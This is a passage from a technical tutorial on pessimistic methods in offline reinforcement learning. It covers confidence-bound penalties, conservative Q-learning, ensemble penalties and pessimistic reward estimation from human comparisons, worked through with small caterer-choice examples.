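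The spurious correlation is the learned policy's estimated value minus its true value, which is the same overshoot as in the optimizer's curse. The learner picks its policy using the data that produced the errors, so that policy tends to follow a path where the estimates are too high.

The intrinsic uncertainty is the error along the best policy's path. That path doesn't depend on the data, so maximization can't select for errors along it. The optimization error is zero or negative as long as the learner always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$.

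Suppose the true mean is 0.6 at the market stall and 0.5 at the harbour stall. With plain value iteration, the manager turns right and loses 0.1. The spurious correlation is 0.5 because the plan's estimated value is 1.0 and its true value is 0.5. The intrinsic uncertainty is 0, and the optimization error is $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$. With the penalty, she turns left and loses nothing. The spurious correlation is $-0.17$ because she underestimates her plan's value, and the intrinsic uncertainty is $+0.17$.

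The general bound follows in a few lines. The estimated backup is within $\Gamma_h$ of the true one. After subtracting $\Gamma_h$, the estimate is therefore never too high, and it is too low by at most $2\Gamma_h$:

$$0 \le \iota_h(s,a) \le 2\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The left inequality makes the spurious correlation zero or negative. The right one limits the intrinsic uncertainty, and the optimization error adds nothing. What remains is

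$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

With one step, this is the bound of $2b(a)$ for single actions. The proof doesn't require $\pi^*$ to be the best policy, so the bound also holds for any other comparator policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey by Jiang and Xie, points out that this is useful when the data cover the best policy badly, because the guarantee can still be informative for a slightly worse policy that they cover well.

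In the lunch outing, if all the penalties are valid, the manager does at most $2(0.10+0.07) = 0.34$ worse than if he had turned left. The bound for turning right is 1.61, which is useless because no lunch is worth more than 1. The poor data on the harbour stall do not weaken the guarantee for the left turn.

*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to this theory, sets the modest goal of doing about as well as the policy that collected the data when the data cover only that policy. Pessimistic value iteration can do better if the data include both good and mediocre choices. If past groups often went to a mediocre stall but also visited a good one many times, the mediocre visits lower the average performance of past behaviour without affecting the learner's guarantee.

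### What the data have to satisfy

Jin and colleagues assume only that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and the next state come from the MDP. The data need not cover every state and action, and whoever collected it may have chosen actions in any way, even by learning from earlier results. For example, last year's manager may have dropped a caterer after one bad lunch. The penalty then has to be wide enough for data collected that way.

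The condition fails if something unrecorded influenced both the choice and the outcome. If groups went to the harbour only on sunny days, and people enjoy any lunch more in the sun, the harbour's ratings are too high for an ordinary day. More records of the same kind would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

### A penalty for pairs that never occurred

Counts are useless when most state-action pairs appear once or never. Jin and colleagues therefore also treat the *linear MDP*, in which a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, describes each pair, and both the expected reward and the chances of each next state are linear in these features. The learner estimates the backup by ridge regression, a form of least squares that also keeps the coefficients small. The penalty is

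$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded sequences, $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of the pair at step $h$ of the $i$-th sequence, $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization (set to 1 in the theorem), and $\beta$ scales the whole penalty. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how much data there is in each direction of feature space.

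Suppose two features measure how Italian and how Japanese a kitchen is. The data contain 100 lunches from purely Italian kitchens, with features $(1,0)$, and four from purely Japanese ones, with features $(0,1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the square root is $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$ for the Italian kitchens and $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ for the Japanese ones. For a fusion kitchen with features $(0.6, 0.8)$, it is 0.36, even though the data contain no lunches from that kitchen, because its quality is estimated from the other two kinds. If every pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$.

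The guarantee holds when $\beta$ is $c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHN/\delta)}$, where $c$ is a constant that Jin and colleagues do not specify. Part of the factor $d$ comes from reusing the data. The next-step value $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the same records as the regression, so the bound has to hold for every value function that might have resulted. Splitting the records into $H$ parts and using a fresh part at each step reduces the factor $d$ to $\sqrt d$ but leaves each regression with less data. Jin and colleagues find this worthwhile when $H$ is smaller than $d$.

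Even so, these margins are too wide for small problems. In the lunch outing, $\beta$ was 1, and the left turn has the higher value for any $\beta$ between about 0.63 and 3.5. Above 3.5, both values are clipped to zero and the rule can no longer distinguish the turns. The theorem's $\beta$ would exceed 8 even with $c = 1$. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the loss shrinks with more data. Anyone applying the method has to choose a smaller $\beta$ by judgement, without a trial run to tune it on.

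### No method can do much better

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset for which the expected ratio

$$\frac{\text{suboptimality}}{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}\,\big]}$$

is at least some positive constant. The upper bound has the same sum multiplied by $2\beta$, so the two match except for factors of $d$, $H$ and a logarithm.

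In their hard problem, a single choice at the start leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to one that gives none. Two of the actions reach the good state with different probabilities, and the rest do no better than the worse of these two. If the data do not show which action is better, the learner may pick the wrong one and get a lower expected reward at each of the $H-1$ steps that follow.

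This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that optimism and plain maximization do as well as pessimism in the worst case, because Jin and colleagues divide the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Pessimism also did better for single choices under a similar weighting.

### Penalties based on the observed variance

A simple penalty for an MDP with a limited number of states is of order $H/\sqrt n$, because the remaining reward can be anywhere between 0 and $H$. This is wasteful if the outcome of an action hardly varies. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace the range with the observed variance, following Bernstein's inequality:

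$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = 2\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(r+\hat V_{h+1})\,L}{n}} + \frac{14HL}{n},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the variance under the transitions and rewards estimated from the data.

The second term is necessary because a small sample can vary less than the distribution it came from. The harbour stall's two ratings are both 1.0, so their observed variance is zero, and without the second term the penalty would be zero where it is most needed. For the turns, a variance of zero is accurate, since turning left always leads to the market hall. But with 100 records, the second term is still $0.28L$, compared with about $0.2\sqrt L$ for the simple penalty, so the variance-based penalty becomes smaller only with more data.

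The advantage of the variance-based penalty grows with the number of steps, $H$. For a given accuracy, the sequential LCB method of Rashidinejad and colleagues needs a number of recorded sequences that grows as $H^5$, according to Yin and Wang's translation of its guarantee. With a better analysis, the simple penalty reduces this to $H^4$. The variance-based penalty reduces it to $H^3$, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. For a ten-step problem, the two improvements together reduce the requirement by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. All three requirements also grow in proportion to the number of states and to the coefficient $C^*$, now computed from how often each policy visits a state and action.

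The required amount of data falls from order $H^4$ to $H^3$ because the variances at the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$. The sum of the $H$ standard deviations is therefore at most $\sqrt{H \cdot H^2} = H^{3/2}$. The simple penalty allows for an uncertainty of order $H$ at each of the $H$ steps, a total of $H^2$. The required amount of data grows with the square of these totals, which gives $H^3$ and $H^4$ respectively.

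If the MDP is deterministic, all the variances are zero and the loss falls as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. If only a few steps involve chance, only those steps contribute to the $1/\sqrt N$ term.

Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound for each individual problem and describe their method as nearly optimal at that level. But the upper and lower bounds differ by the square root of the ratio of $H$ to the frequency of the rarest recorded pair. With ten steps and a rarest pair that appears 1% of the time, that is a factor of about 32. They attribute the gap to technical reasons.

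The best policy may take actions that never appear in the data. A modified version of the algorithm handles this case by treating every such action as a dead end with no further reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of at most 1, and the best policy has a 10% chance of first taking an action absent from the data at the third of ten steps. The resulting loss is at most 0.8, which is 10% of the maximum reward from the remaining eight steps. More data from the same source cannot reduce that loss.

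### One lower bound for the whole policy

Step-by-step penalties are also loose because they assume that the estimate is at its worst at every step simultaneously. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) instead look for the worst value function consistent with the data as a whole.

For each policy $\pi$, they consider a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions $f(s,a)$ for its value. If $f$ is correct, then $f(s,a)$ should be close to the reward plus $f$ at the next state, on average over the recorded transitions. They keep the functions whose average squared violation $\mathcal E(f,\pi)$ is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$, after correcting for the noise in the rewards and next states. The policy's lower bound is the smallest value that any of these functions assigns to it in the starting state $s_0$, and the learner chooses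 the policy with the highest lower bound:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{f\,:\,\mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon} f(s_0,\pi).$$

In the lunch outing, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the amounts by which $f$ understates the backups for the left turn and the market stall. With 100 and 200 records, consistency requires that $100e_1^2 + 200e_2^2$ not exceed a limit. If that limit is 1, either error can reach its earlier penalty, 0.10 or 0.07, but not both at once. Their largest possible sum is $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/200} = 0.12$ instead of 0.17, so the left turn's value is 0.48 instead of 0.43. The right turn's value rises from 0.19 to 0.29. With $H$ equally uncertain steps, the total penalty grows as $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. This comparison somewhat overstates the joint bound's advantage, because a guarantee for the whole function requires a higher limit than a guarantee for one pair.

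In the linear case, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' by a factor of order $d$ if there are few actions, but data splitting can remove a similar factor from the step-by-step penalty, though it worsens the bound by an amount that depends on $H$. The larger advantage of Xie and colleagues' method is that it applies more generally, because it doesn't need a valid penalty for every state and action. A step-by-step method does, and nobody has a general recipe for one when the value function is, say, a neural network. Xie and colleagues instead assume that $\mathcal F$ contains a good approximation to each policy's value and to the backup of every function in $\mathcal F$. The second condition is called *completeness*.

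Their coverage condition is also weaker than a limit on $C^*$. The comparator may visit state-action pairs that are rare in the data, as long as no function in $\mathcal F$ fits the data well but is badly wrong on the pairs the comparator visits.

The disadvantage of the exact method is that it has to solve a separate minimization for every policy, which is infeasible for a large policy class. Xie and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that alternates between two steps. It first finds a function that fits the data while giving the current policy a low value at the starting state, and then shifts the policy towards the actions to which this function assigns high values. After the last iteration, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it produced.

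This version can run in practice if the fitting step is solvable, but its guarantee is much weaker. Halving the error bound takes four times as much data with the exact method, but with the approximation it takes eight times as much in the linear case and 32 times as much in general. Xie and colleagues consider the general figure conservative and left experiments to later work. *OPRIDE* (2026), for example, still uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as a base algorithm for offline learning from preferences.

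### How the theory stands

Yin and colleagues rank the field's assumptions about the data from strongest to weakest. The strongest requires the data to include every reachable state and action, a weaker one limits the frequency ratios for all policies, and the weakest requires only that the data cover one optimal policy. Pessimism made it possible to work with the weakest assumption. Tight guarantees are recent even for the simplest cases, those with a limited number of states or with linear features.

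The worst-case question is now answered for a limited number of states. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, credits Li and colleagues with settling it for methods that first estimate the MDP. Much less is known about function approximation. Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and that offline learning is still poorly understood when the true value function lies outside the chosen class. He recommends estimating coverage before deploying a policy, and collecting more data if coverage is poor.

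All the methods above also assume that the data contain a reward for every step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies data with only one score per sequence, a problem motivated partly by human feedback on language models. It again assumes only that the data cover a single good policy, but it finds that learning may require an infeasible amount of data when the objective is a nonlinear function of the whole sequence.

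## Lowering neural value estimates with conservative Q-learning

A simulated robot's state is a list of joint positions and speeds, and hardly any exact state occurs twice in a dataset, so counts are again useless. Researchers estimate values in such problems with a deep neural network $Q(s,a)$, which returns the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under a given policy. The other exact penalties described so far don't carry over to such a network either. The joint bound of Xie and colleagues takes too much computation, and the penalty for linear MDPs requires fixed features, whereas a network's features change during training. Steier warns that applying the linear guarantees to arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence.

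Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a rough measure of uncertainty is often good enough online, because it only has to encourage exploration. The measure has to be much more accurate offline.

Many earlier methods therefore kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but this did not correct the network's errors. Kumar and colleagues tested one of these methods, BEAR, on recordings of an expert policy for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. BEAR's network gave the best of several random actions a higher value than the expert's actions. The gap grew during training, and eventually the policy got worse. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead trains the network to give low values where the policy departs from the data.

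### The training objective

For each recorded transition, ordinary value learning compares $Q(s,a)$ with a target $y$, and the difference between them is the *temporal-difference error*. The target is a Bellman backup computed from that transition alone, in which the network's previous estimate for the next state is multiplied by a discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training fits the network only at recorded actions, but the targets use its values for the policy's actions, which may be absent from the data. If the network overestimates the value of an absent action, the overestimate passes into the targets.

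CQL adds two terms, weighted by a number $\alpha$:

$$\min_Q\; \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]}_{\text{temporal-difference error}} \;+\; \alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]}_{\text{pushes down}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]}_{\text{pushes up}}\Big).$$

The first new term lowers the values of actions that the policy favours, and the second raises the values of actions in the data. The two cancel for an action that is equally frequent under the policy and in the data. The main version in the experiments replaces the first term with $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth maximum that most strongly lowers the values that are currently highest. Kumar and colleagues needed about 20 extra lines of code to implement the method.

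### The penalty in a table

If the learner stores a separate value for each state and action, the effect of these terms has an exact formula. Take one state, and let $\pi_{\text{data}}(a)$ be the share of its records in which action $a$ occurs. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives

$$\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big) + \alpha\big(\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\big) = 0,$$

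and therefore

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose an office ordered from the pizzeria on 90% of days and from the noodle bar on the rest, and the manager is considering an even split.

| Caterer | Share of the data | Share under the policy | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzeria | 0.9 | 0.5 | $+0.44\alpha$ |
| Noodle bar | 0.1 | 0.5 | $-4\alpha$ |

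The average under the new policy falls by $0.5 \times 4\alpha - 0.5 \times 0.44\alpha = 1.78\alpha$, while the average under last year's policy stays the same. The fall is always $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{data}}(a))^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)},$$

which is the *chi-squared divergence* of the policy from the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree. It reacts to rare actions much more strongly than the KL divergence does. If the noodle bar's share of the data fell from 10% to 1%, the chi-squared divergence would rise from 1.78 to 24.3 and the KL divergence only from 0.51 to 1.61. (Some methods for language models use it as a penalty for the same reason.)

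The pizzeria's value is now $0.44\alpha$ too high. CQL's lower bound therefore holds for the policy's average value but not for each action. If the manager switched to ordering only pizza, the stored value would overstate what she gets, and she would have to retrain the values for the new policy.

Dropping the push-up term would give a lower bound for every action. The changes would be $-0.56\alpha$ and $-5\alpha$, so the policy's average would fall by $2.78\alpha$, which is more than choosing between policies requires. On three hopper datasets, this version underestimated the policy's value by 23 to 157 points, compared with 7 to 43 for the full objective. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the push-up term has to use the data's action frequencies. With any other distribution, the extra terms would raise the average value of some policy.

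### When the bound holds

The theorem for a fixed policy assumes a table of values and data that contain every action at every recorded state. If an action were absent, the push-down term could lower its value without limit. The push-down term must also use the same policy whose value the learner is estimating, and $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold proportional to the sampling error at a state divided by the chi-squared divergence there. Under these conditions, the policy's estimated value is below its true value at every recorded state, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

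The threshold for $\alpha$ falls as the dataset grows, and without sampling error any positive $\alpha$ would be large enough. But where the policy matches the data, the divergence is zero and no $\alpha$ is large enough. The estimate there is unpenalized, so sampling error can push it above the true value. Overestimation is least dangerous in this case because the policy is only repeating the behavior in the data.

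Penalties also accumulate over time. If every state resembled the lunch example and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the policy's estimated value would be $178\alpha$ too low, apart from sampling error.

In practice the policy changes throughout training. A second theorem covers this case if the policy stays close enough to the one that the current values imply. In the lunch example, the two policies may differ by up to 0.36 in the probability they give either caterer. To keep the policy from changing too fast, Kumar and colleagues gave it a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the value network's.

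The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear features and to an idealized network that takes one small gradient step at a time, provided that $\alpha$ also offsets the error from the network's limited ability to fit the values. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work. CQL penalizes actions only at recorded states, and the trained policy may reach states that were not recorded.

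### The penalty ignores the amount of data

For the tabular case, Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL finds the policy with the highest estimated return minus $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, summed along the policy's path. We can solve this for the two caterers. If the noodle bar's average rating is higher by $\Delta$, the chosen policy orders noodles with probability

$$0.1 + 0.045\,\frac{\Delta}{\alpha},$$

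up to a maximum of 1. With $\Delta = 1$, that is always for $\alpha = 0.05$, 55% of the time for $\alpha = 0.1$, and 14.5% for $\alpha = 1$. A large $\alpha$ turns the method into imitation.

The formula does not include the number of ratings. The manager would order the same mixture after ten lunches as after ten million, even though the margin of a lower confidence bound would be 1,000 times smaller after ten million. CQL measures how far the policy departs from the data, which is only a rough substitute for uncertainty about an action's value. To account for the amount of data, the user has to lower $\alpha$ as the dataset grows. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the action's count, but this requires counts again.

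They also prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour, up to a margin that shrinks with more data at the states the policy visits. This guarantee resembles the one for the LCB rule, but here the margin grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### The experiments of 2020

Kumar and colleagues evaluated CQL mainly on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets released the same year. On D4RL's scale, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The simpler tasks use walking robots and data from a random, mediocre or expert policy, or a mixture of these. In the antmaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze by combining parts of recorded routes, though there may be no single recorded route from start to goal. Each CQL score is an average over four training runs.

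| Dataset | Imitation | Best policy-constraint method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre data | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Walker, mediocre data | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert data | 11.3 | 10.8 | 98.7 |
| Hopper, random and expert data | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert data | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Large antmaze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

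CQL's advantage was small when the data came from one policy and often very large when it came from several. A method that stays close to a mixture of good and bad behaviour copies some of the bad, whereas CQL can use the rewards to tell the good from the bad. On the robot-hand tasks, CQL's improvements look less impressive than the paper's claim that it scored two to nine times as high as the next method. Several of those ratios compare scores below 10 with scores near zero, and plain imitation did better than CQL on the pen task in the table.

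A version of CQL learned to play Atari games from 1% of the data recorded by an agent that had trained online. It scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the best earlier method scored 384. With 10% of the data, the gap on Q\*bert was smaller, at 13,856 to 8,624, and CQL came second on Asterix.

The experiments also tested the lower bound directly. On the three hopper datasets, CQL underestimated its policy's value, while the alternatives overestimated it. On the mediocre hopper data, taking the minimum of two value networks produced an estimate 26 trillion too high. With 20 networks, the estimate was still 885,000 too high.

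Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, could not reproduce CQL's antmaze results despite extensive tuning, so they used the published numbers. On the two large mazes, they list 15.8 and 14.9 for CQL and 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, a later method that avoids evaluating actions that are not in the dataset. Researchers still use the CQL penalty as a component, for example in *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which trains several agents together.

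Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the conservative penalty but change the target to use recorded rewards from several steps instead of one. This moves the estimates towards the value of the recorded behaviour and, they say, reduces excessive pessimism. They report significantly higher D4RL scores than single-step methods. Because they made the comparison themselves and used the same benchmark, it is moderate evidence that plain CQL is too pessimistic.

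### Penalizing disagreement between networks

An ensemble of value networks offers a more direct substitute for a confidence bound. The networks differ only in their random initial weights. They tend to agree where the data determine the value and to disagree elsewhere, so the learner can subtract a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. (Developers of language models use ensembles of reward models in a similar way.)

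Ghasemipour and colleagues found that most methods of this kind compute one pessimistic target, such as the mean minus the standard deviation at the next state, and train every network on it. This can make the final estimate too high, because a network's value for one action depends on the targets for others, sometimes with a negative weight. For example, a straight line fitted to points at 0 and 1 has a height at $-0.5$ equal to 1.5 times the height of the first point minus 0.5 times the height of the second.

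Suppose the target at 0 is certain, the target at 1 has a standard deviation of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Pessimism lowers the uncertain target by 0.9, which raises the value at $-0.5$ by 0.45. If the direct penalty from the networks' disagreement there is only 0.1, the net result is a bonus of 0.35.

Training each network on its own target avoids this. Each network's errors then keep their signs through the backups, and the learner takes the standard deviation only at the end. In the example, if the two errors are independent, the penalty is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.45^2} = 0.46$. The penalty can't be negative because it is a standard deviation.

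Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the corresponding result for infinitely wide networks. In their 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action 221 times. On the antmaze tasks, shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 networks. Independent targets, used in a method called MSG, scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the large mazes with 64 networks. The two implementations differ by two lines of code. The CQL paper cites a standard technique that uses shared targets, so the huge overestimates in its ensemble comparison may partly have the same cause.

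MSG also has weaknesses. Its D4RL scores use the best settings for each task, which someone working offline could not have identified. On the simpler walking tasks, it was only competitive with CQL. When the data contain only expert behaviour, the networks have no examples of bad actions to generalize from when estimating the value of unfamiliar ones, so Ghasemipour and colleagues add a CQL-style penalty to each network. Sixty-four networks also trained at about a ninth of the speed of one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights to save compute failed on the antmazes for most settings.

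### Choosing the penalty without a trial run

The theorem's threshold for $\alpha$ contains constants that nobody knows for a real robot. On Atari, Kumar and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 4 with 1% of the data, 1 with 10%, and 0.5 with 20%, which is consistent with the theory that $\alpha$ can shrink as data grows. For the robot tasks, they let the algorithm adjust $\alpha$ during training. It raises $\alpha$ whenever the smooth maximum of the values exceeds the average value of the recorded actions by more than a budget $\tau$. This worked better than a fixed $\alpha$ of 5, and much better on the antmazes. But the user still has to choose $\tau$. Kumar and colleagues used 10 for the walking robots and 5 for the robot hand and the kitchen tasks.

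A low training error isn't enough to make the choice, because it measures the fit only at recorded actions, and the danger comes from unrecorded ones. Kumar and colleagues also list finding a simple rule for when to stop training as an open problem.

For a new dataset, Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend starting with strong pessimism, subtracting at least four to eight standard deviations. They would then tune the weight on the CQL-style penalty, using more weight if the data are narrow or if small deviations have large consequences. Only afterwards would they test whether less pessimism gives a better policy. The first step can be done without a trial, but the last requires some way to tell which policy is better. When the data have poor coverage, Steier suggests using the records to estimate an interval for each policy's value, without trying to improve the policy. If the intervals overlap,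 the data cannot show which $\alpha$ is better, and the more cautious setting is easier to defend.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic method can score well on benchmarks without learning much from the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by $-1$. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods, including CQL, on D4RL and robot-arm tasks. Many agents still did well. On some hopper data, agents trained on wrong rewards outperformed both the recorded behaviour and imitation, and occasionally agents trained on the true reward.

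Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the long recordings are those in which it stayed upright. A pessimistic agent assigns a low value to any path that leads out of the data. To stay within the data for long, the hopper has to keep its balance, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximizes the reward it receives, subject to staying within the data. Imitation doesn't have this property, because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a state where the recordings stop.

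For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which a hopper or walker episode ended. This put falling outside the data, which contributes to the effect.

The effect disappears when an agent can stay within the data and still perform poorly. All recordings of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm on datasets that mixed many policies, because there were more ways to stay within the data. Broad coverage lets a learner find a better policy with the right reward, but it also makes the learner more dependent on having that reward.

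CQL was among the methods less robust to wrong rewards. With them, it failed almost completely on the walker data, except on the expert recordings, so its good walker scores from 2020 probably reflect the rewards. When a method still does well with wrong rewards, its D4RL score doesn't show whether it learned from the rewards or stayed within well-chosen data. Li and colleagues recommend reporting wrong-reward scores alongside the usual ones.

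The same mechanism can make a policy safer. Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe transitions from a safety benchmark and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. The agents performed comparably to the best specialized method for each task, except on one family of tasks, but Li and colleagues call this result preliminary. They also warn that if the recorded behaviour conflicts with what the user wants, a pessimistic agent will stay close to that behaviour even when the reward is right.

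## Building a lower bound on a reward learned from comparisons

The methods described so far start from recorded rewards. Human comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards, so they set no lower limit on the reward of any single response. A lower bound learned from comparisons therefore applies to the difference between a response's reward and that of some reference.

Subtracting the same reference from every option doesn't change which has the highest reward, but it changes how uncertain each one looks. Suppose an office's staff have compared the pizzeria with the curry house 100 times, and the curry house with the noodle bar four times. Apart from a common factor, $n$ comparisons between two caterers give a squared uncertainty of $1/n$, and these squared uncertainties add along the chain. The curry house's lead over the pizzeria therefore has an uncertainty of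 $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.10$, and the noodle bar's lead over the pizzeria has $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/4} = 0.51$. If the manager measures rewards against the noodle bar instead, the noodle bar has no uncertainty and the pizzeria has 0.51. If no chain of comparisons connects two caterers, the data contain no information about which is better.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood, step by step

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this into a method for language models, called *pessimistic MLE* (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation). They treat the problem as a contextual bandit and assume that the reward is linear,

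$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

The $d$ features in $\phi(x,y)$ describe a prompt and a response. They usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and they stay fixed. If every feature vector has norm at most $L$ and every parameter vector $\theta$ has norm at most $B$, all rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$.

The first step is to fit $\theta$. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the maximum likelihood estimate is

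$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}.$$

Liu and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A feature with the same value in both responses cancels out of the formula.

The next step measures how much the comparisons reveal about each direction of feature space:

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

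This matrix has the same role as $\Lambda_h$ in the penalty for linear MDPs, but it is built from feature differences instead of features. If annotators compared pairs of responses that differ only in length, $\Sigma$ is zero in every other direction.

The third step collects all the parameters that remain plausible:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta) \le f^2, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

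With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter satisfies this condition. The plausible parameters form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in directions with many comparisons and wide elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues do not specify the constant $C$. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the ellipsoid's width finite, and $1/\gamma$ accounts for comparisons that carry little information.

The fourth step finds a policy's worst plausible value. Let $\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and $v$ the feature vector of the reference. The policy's lead over the reference is $\theta^\top(\phi_\pi - v)$, and its minimum over the ellipsoid is

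$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi - v) - f\sqrt{(\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

This is the estimated lead minus an uncertainty penalty. The limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$ can only raise the minimum, so the formula remains a valid lower bound. The last step is to choose the policy with the highest $\hat J(\pi)$.

The penalty applies to the policy's average features, not to each response separately. If a policy writes longer answers than the reference to half of the prompts and shorter ones to the other half, uncertainty about the value of length can cancel out, which makes the penalty smaller than the average of separate penalties. But one can no longer choose the best response to each prompt independently.

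### The reference decides what counts as uncertain

Zhu and colleagues explain the need for $v$ with two responses to one prompt, which have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Suppose that both are in English and only the first cites a source. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so every comparison is about the source. Without a reference vector, the square root in the penalty for the first response is

$$\sqrt{\frac1\lambda + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}},$$

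which is about 10 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 100 at $\lambda = 0.0001$, and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The penalty includes the unknown value of being in English, which is irrelevant because both responses are in English. If $v$ is the feature vector of the second response, the English feature cancels and the square root becomes $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, which is at most 1.

The reference can also change which response wins. Suppose the estimated reward for including a source is 0.5, and take $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Without a reference vector, the two responses' penalties are both about 10 and differ by only 0.05, so the rule picks the sourced response, as plain maximum likelihood would. If the unsourced response is the reference, the sourced response has a lead of 0.5 but a penalty of 1.0, so the rule picks the unsourced one. If the sourced response is the reference,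 the rule picks it. The reference has no penalty, so an alternative wins only if its estimated lead over the reference exceeds its penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

### What the method guarantees

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality of the chosen policy is at most

$$2f\sqrt{(\phi_{\pi^*}-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi_{\pi^*}-v)}.$$

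The proof uses the same three inequalities as for single actions, and $\pi^*$ can again be any comparator policy. The square root measures coverage and is small if the comparisons contain plenty of information about the direction from the reference to the comparator. If the square root is at most $\Lambda$, the loss falls in proportion to $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, treating $\gamma$ as a constant.

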